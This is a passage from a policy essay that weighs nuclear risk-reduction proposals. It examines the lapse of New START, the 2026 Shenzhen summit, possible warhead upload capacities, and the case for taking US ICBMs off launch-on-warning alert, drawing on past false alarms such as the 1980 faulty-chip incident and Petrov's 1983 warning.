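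Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect New START's limits only as long as the United States did. DeCamp reports that, as of late September, neither country showed any sign of having deployed extra warheads or launchers. But Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, explain that a promise to respect the limits is weaker than it sounds, because the treaty's definitions have lapsed along with its inspections. Lewis gives the example of the Oreshnik, which Putin can call an ICBM or an intermediate-range missile as it suits him. Lewis thinks placing it in Belarus broke New START, which banned basing strategic weapons abroad.

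### China and the Shenzhen summit

Trump called in February for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". His officials wanted it to cover China, as well as Russia's shorter-range and newly invented weapons. In January, though, Trump had told *The New York Times* that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese.

China refused at once. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that the United States and Russia had a special responsibility to cut their arsenals first, and urged Washington to accept Putin's offer. The Pentagon estimates that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and will have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to the Washington Examiner's *US-Russia nuclear treaty to expire as attention turns to China’s expanding arsenal*. China therefore has little to gain from a three-way treaty. Equal limits at New START's level would not constrain it for years, and a lower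 limit for China alone would keep its arsenal permanently smaller than the other two. Russia says that if China is included, Britain and France should be too.

On 28 September Peskov complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time. Less than two months later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. Their declaration of 19 November promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and repeated the 1985 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. It set no timetable for the dialogue and contained no limits on weapons, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

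The day before the summit, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) suggested that a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to start expert talks, would be a significant result. The leaders made the commitment but published no directives. The five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 that has achieved little, and their 2022 joint statement went further than the Shenzhen declaration, as the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) argues.

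In one small sign of movement, Xi's own statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks whether he would give up 2,000, so China may well still hold to the condition in private.

Russia has since become less interested in the old treaty. On 5 December Lavrov told the Doha Forum that returning to lapsed agreements would hardly be useful, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026). He cited French plans to extend nuclear deterrence to other European countries and said Russia could not ignore the arsenals of America's allies.

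### How many warheads each side could add

Both countries have warheads in storage and missiles with room for more of them. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, estimates what each could add:

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia | US speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds | days or weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 (800 to 900 if every missile were full) | 200 to 300 | many months |
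| ICBMs | up to 400 | about 400 | slower, and several years to refill 50 empty silos |

Russia could also load its bombers fairly quickly, and it faces similar constraints on its missiles. If both countries loaded all their missiles and bombers to capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this is highly unlikely. Fully loaded submarine missiles would leave commanders no way to launch a smaller attack, and live weapons on bombers would be more exposed to accidents and terrorists.

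The fastest of these increases, loading weapons onto bombers, was already legal under New START. Each bomber counted as one warhead, so the United States could have loaded all 800 bomber weapons without coming closer to the limit. The treaty did restrain missiles, to which the United States could realistically add 800 to 900 warheads and Russia 600 to 700.

### Did the treaty lower the risk?

The treaty's defenders argue mainly that it makes each side's nuclear forces more predictable. General John Hyten, who commanded US nuclear forces, valued the inspections for showing what Russia had, and the limits for showing what it could have later. Suppose a Russian planner knows from data and inspections that 400 American ICBMs carry one warhead each. Without that information, he has to allow for 800 warheads. If Russia adds warheads to be safe, American planners have to allow for those, and both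 countries can end up with more weapons than either wanted. China may then build more as well.

Opponents say the treaty limited the wrong things. It left out China, and it did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons, in which Russia has a large advantage. It also missed some new Russian systems, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, said the treaty came from "a bygone era", Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026) reports. Others questioned the value of a treaty whose inspections Russia could simply stop.

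The last objection is only partly right. The treaty could not make Russia admit inspectors, but Russia seems to have stayed at or near the limits for three years after it suspended its participation. Critics predicted in 2010 that Russia would shrink its forces with or without a treaty. They may have been right about launchers, since Russia had only 540 deployed missiles and bombers in 2022, when the treaty allowed 700. But it was only one warhead below the limit of 1,550, which suggests that the warhead limit constrained it.

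The objection about China is stronger, but it justifies dropping the limits only if the United States needs more warheads to deter China and Russia together. Charles Richard, another former commander of US nuclear forces, argues that comparing totals does not work for two rivals who have to be deterred in different ways. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, replied that another year of limits would not have interfered with the American response to China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With New START Set to Expire, Experts Foresee a New Era*. She also feared that Russia could add warheads faster. Her argument is more convincing for a single year, because adding most of the extra American warheads to missiles would take many months anyway.

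New START probably lowered the risk of nuclear war a little. It slowed an arms race and kept officials in contact, though that contact had largely ended by 2023. It did not give leaders more time to decide in a crisis, and the 1,550 warheads it let each side deploy are enough to destroy either country. Even if both countries deployed all their stored warheads, their arsenals would still be far smaller than those Ord feared.

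Renewing New START in 2021 was easy for Biden but much harder for a donor to bring about, since a donor could have done little to change an American election. Accepting Putin's offer in 2025 would have been just as easy for Trump, because it required no treaty and, as a non-binding commitment, probably no Senate vote. Democrats in both houses introduced resolutions urging Trump to negotiate with Russia, but he wanted a bigger deal and let the deadline pass.

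## Taking ICBMs off hair-trigger alert

A US president could adopt Ord's third proposal without Russia's agreement, but its wording combines two separate practices: keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes, and planning to launch them on warning of an attack. A president could rule out launching on warning while keeping every missile ready, or could leave the plans unchanged and remove parts from the missiles so that nobody could launch them in time.

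US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, describes its most ready weapons as being on "day-to-day alert", according to Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. Nearly all ICBMs and several submarines at sea are on this alert. Bombers have been off alert since September 1991, on the orders of George H. W. Bush. Officials tend to call launch on warning "launch under attack", though some writers use that phrase only for a launch after the first warheads have landed.

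### From detection to launch

Satellites detect the heat of a Russian ICBM's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself several minutes later. Because the two systems respond to different things, a single fault or odd reflection should not cause a false alarm in both.

Two senators described the next steps in a report to the Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Duty officers at four command posts first held a "missile display conference". If the commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, thought the threat might be real, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the third stage, a "missile attack conference", included the president.

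According to Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, the launch procedure still works roughly as follows. Advisers take the president through the options, and the president picks one and proves his identity with codes from a card. The Pentagon then sends a short encrypted order. Missile crews check the order before they turn their keys, and nobody can stop an ICBM after launch.

According to Brown and Lewis, launching an ICBM takes two minutes and launching a submarine missile takes twelve. Officers also need time to confer and explain the options, so published estimates of the president's time to decide are about half the 22 minutes calculated above for an ICBM attack. Brown and Lewis cite a maximum of twelve minutes, and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, says less than ten.

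Silos add to the pressure because their locations are known. Russia can aim warheads at each one, so a president who waits may lose most of the 400 missiles in them. Submarines at sea are hidden, so their missiles will still be available if the president waits. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) gives the example of a U.S. force with 2,000 deployed warheads, half of them on submarines, and two-thirds of the submarines at sea. About 650 warheads would survive even if an attack destroyed everything else.

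Submarines do not remove all the pressure to launch quickly. Planners on both sides also feared an attack that killed the leaders or cut their communications before anyone could order retaliation. The United States built underground and airborne command posts to guard against this. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could send launch orders to surviving missiles after an attack.

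### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in a memo to President Carter that a simulated attack, meant for testing, had got into the live display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Within a minute, officers at two other command posts, which also received data directly from the satellites and radars, noticed that these were detecting nothing. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in under six minutes, and the officers never convened the president's conference. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. But ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, the plane without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

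Other accounts are more alarming. The Arms Control Association says US bombers and missiles went on full alert, which Brown's memo contradicts. A later National Security Archive summary says that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he was reassuring the president about a system he was responsible for, so the timing is still uncertain. The warning at least looked convincing at first. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says it had all the signs of an attack on command centres, bombers and missiles.

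A faulty 46-cent chip caused a false alarm at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of missiles detected, normally zero, to check that the lines worked. The chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. The display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and ICBMs, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their planes and started the engines.

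The officers soon doubted the warning because the sensors showed nothing, and the numbers followed no pattern and differed between command posts. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Even so, the conference triggered a routine procedure, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for it, and bomber crews started their engines again. That alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

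One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the first call to November 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date looks right because the hour fits and 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip would have produced.

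The third alarm came from a Soviet satellite warning system, which reported an American ICBM, then four more, just after midnight on 26 September 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his commanders the warning was false, though he later put the odds at 50-50. He had reason to doubt it because people had questioned the system's reliability and Soviet officers expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles. The satellites had picked up light reflecting off a cloud, according to Prospect's *How to save humanity from extinction* (2023). The alarm seems to have gone no higher than Petrov's commanders.

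On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia beforehand, but the notice had not gone far enough up the chain of command. Russian officers thought the rocket might be a nuclear missile, and someone activated the case that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to order a launch. The officers then worked out that the rocket was heading out to sea, as NTI's *Building Global Security by Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* recounts.

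De-alerting US ICBMs would have mattered most in 1979 and 1980, when American officers saw an apparent attack. But those alarms ended well short of a launch. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 missile display conferences on possible threats to North America and four threat assessment conferences, but they had never held a missile attack conference. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. De-alerting would have provided a last safeguard if the earlier safeguards had failed.

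The missiles that might have been launched by mistake in 1983 and 1995 were Soviet or Russian, so de-alerting American ICBMs could have helped only by making a sudden American attack less believable. That might have made Petrov's job a little easier in 1983. It would not have helped in 1995, because the rocket came from Norway, which has no American silos, and an officer who feared an attack would have suspected a submarine. To prevent that kind of mistake, Russia would have had to de-alert its own missiles or get better information. Bill Clinton and Yeltsin discussed a joint centre for sharing warning data in 1998, but it never opened.

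### Ways to slow a launch

Brown and Lewis list several physical changes, and the National Academy of Sciences explains how another country could check some of them.

| Change | How Russia could check it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Store the warheads away from the missiles | Inspectors or remote monitors | A few storage sites are easier to destroy than 400 silos |
| Remove guidance units or other parts | Inspectors or remote monitors | Crews would have to refit every missile in a crisis |
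| Pin open a safety switch in each silo | Inspectors would have to go inside | Crews could reverse it fairly quickly |
| Bury the silo lids under several metres of soil | Satellites | Everyone would see the digging in a crisis |
| Drop launch on warning from plans but keep missiles ready | No reliable way | Russia would have to take America's word for it |

The de-alerting measures that are easiest to verify also tend to leave the missiles more vulnerable. Verification has also become harder because inspections under New START stopped in 2020. De-alerting is even harder to verify on submarines, because a navy can't easily prove that a boat is unable to fire without revealing its location. The National Academy of Sciences therefore suggested de-alerting silo-based missiles first and working out what to do about submarines later.

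The last option in the table would benefit Americans mostly by making their own president less likely to launch by mistake, and that benefit doesn't depend on whether Russia believes the policy has changed. Brown and Lewis favour a version in which the president tells the armed forces to plan on retaliating over days, and to treat weapons on alert as a way of buying time to confirm an attack. A related proposal, "decide under attack", would let the president order retaliation at once but have it carried out later, at a set hour. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War*, Dumbacher doubts that the military would adopt it, because of its effects on deterrence and on allies' confidence.

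### Is "hair-trigger" fair?

Strategic Command objects that the phrase "hair trigger" ignores the safeguards and deliberate steps that a launch requires. Charles Richard compared ICBMs to cars parked in a driveway, which are ready to go but don't drive off by themselves, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* (2021). This is a good answer to fears of an accidental or unauthorised launch, but von Hippel worries that the president might order a launch by mistake. The crew can use the safeguards in the silo to check that the order is genuine, but not to check whether the attack is real.

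Defenders add that the president doesn't have to launch on warning. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that US forces can absorb an attack and still retaliate, and the Heritage Foundation says a president who doubted the data could wait. Von Hippel replies that Strategic Command would press the president to launch if it believed the warning. He also notes that a 1977 exercise may be the only time a president has practised the decision. Nobody knows how a president would behave, but the option to wait is less useful to a president who has ten minutes to decide and has never practised doing so.

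The two sides also disagree about what the option adds to deterrence. Robert Scher, a defence official under Obama, argued that an enemy can't count on destroying the ICBMs if the president might launch them first. Von Hippel answers that if 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea don't deter an attack, the threat to launch ICBMs on warning won't either. In other words, the extra deterrence matters only to an attacker willing to accept retaliation from the submarines. Von Hippel's argument is stronger as long as the submarines stay hidden and can receive orders.

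The Heritage Foundation also argues that a real attack would probably come during a crisis, so officers would have reason to doubt a warning that came at any other time. But false alarms can also happen during a crisis, when people would be more likely to believe them. Scott Sagan makes this point about 1979 and 1980, when a Soviet missile test at the wrong moment might have made officers much more nervous. Petrov's alarm came in the same month that Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner.

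The most serious objection to physical de-alerting is that if both countries began putting their missiles back on alert in a crisis, each might be tempted to attack before the other finished. The Obama administration gave this reason for keeping the ICBMs ready in its 2010 review of nuclear policy. The National Academy of Sciences had already proposed de-alerting only if enough weapons would survive any plausible attack, which largely answers the objection. The submarines meet that condition today, so Russia would gain little by striking silos whose missiles were not yet back on alert. Still, a frightened government might not reason so calmly, and re-alerting would look like preparation for war. Dropping launch on warning from the plans avoids the problem, because the missiles would already be ready.

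### Why presidents kept the posture

In 2000 George W. Bush said the United States should take as many weapons as possible off "high-alert, hair-trigger status". Two years later his administration's nuclear review concluded that none had that status. Barack Obama promised in 2007 to work with Russia to take both countries' missiles off hair-trigger alert. In its 2010 review, his administration kept the alert posture "for the present" and promised better command systems and a study of other ways to base ICBMs. In 2013 he told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launch under attack, while keeping the ability to do it.

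Both men had to rely on advice from the organisation that would carry out the change. Von Hippel blames its targeting plans. He says that every US missile warhead has a target, and that Strategic Command cares more about covering all the targets than about avoiding a mistaken launch. If the ICBMs might be destroyed before launch, planners can't be sure of hitting those missiles' targets. Another weakness of Obama's promise was that it depended on Russia, unlike Ord's version. NTI also wants the two countries to act together, which would do more to prevent a repeat of 1983 or 1995 but would let Russia block the change.

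Congress has been another obstacle, because its annual defence acts in recent years have barred the Pentagon from spending money to lower the ICBMs' alert level. The ban covers work on the missiles, but probably not a president's instructions about when to use them. Brown and Lewis say a president who wants more time to decide has to ask for it by changing those instructions.

### The posture in 2026

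There is no public sign that the second Trump administration has changed the alert posture. Hays reports that the United States deliberately doesn't disclose whether its plans mainly assume launching on warning, launching after the first explosions or waiting until the attack is over.

The next ICBM, Sentinel, will also be based in silos, so it will create the same pressure to launch early. Von Hippel has given up on persuading the Pentagon to de-alert and wants to scrap the ICBMs. He argued in 2024 that Sentinel's cost overruns and delays gave Congress a rare opportunity to do so. Scrapping the missiles would eliminate the pressure to launch them early, but it would require far more from Congress than de-alerting.

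Warning systems still produce false reports. In July 2026 Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, published *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), a study of Strategic Command's 2011 rules for missile warning, which may since have changed. The rules state that false reports can never be eliminated. They require both heat sensors and radar for warning of an attack on North America. For shorter-range missiles abroad, the rules allow more false reports so that warnings go out faster. Operators of the regional system that tracks these missiles normally have to take two actions to send a warning, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis. The regional system shares satellites and ground stations with the system that warns of an attack on the United States, and Hayes fears that errors could spread from one to the other.

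Artificial intelligence might give the president more time. Hays says that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, which would allow a longer discussion among more people. Dumbacher thinks the main danger is that AI could feed inaccurate information into the system, and notes that good training data would be hard to produce. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so much of the data would have to be simulated.

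Recent proposals mostly don't address alert levels. In August 2026 NTI published *Reducing Nuclear Risks* (Williams, 2026), which offers six options for countries without nuclear weapons, covering nuclear testing, the spread of weapons and new technology, but not alert levels. Since 2020 NTI has worked with other groups to promote "fail-safe" reviews, in which each nuclear power checks its own safeguards. The United States held one in the early 1990s. A review needs no agreement with a rival and doesn't make any missile slower to launch, so it avoids the main objections to de-alerting. It may find faults like the 1980 chip failure, but it would not give a president more time to decide.

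Nobody knows how much risk de-alerting would remove, because estimates of the chance of a launch on a false alarm differ by more than a factor of a hundred. There is still a good case for ending launch on warning, since the submarines make waiting fairly safe and a mistaken launch could not be undone. Campaigners needed to persuade only the president, and twice they seemed to have persuaded the eventual winner before the election. But they could not hold him to it once his own officials advised against it.
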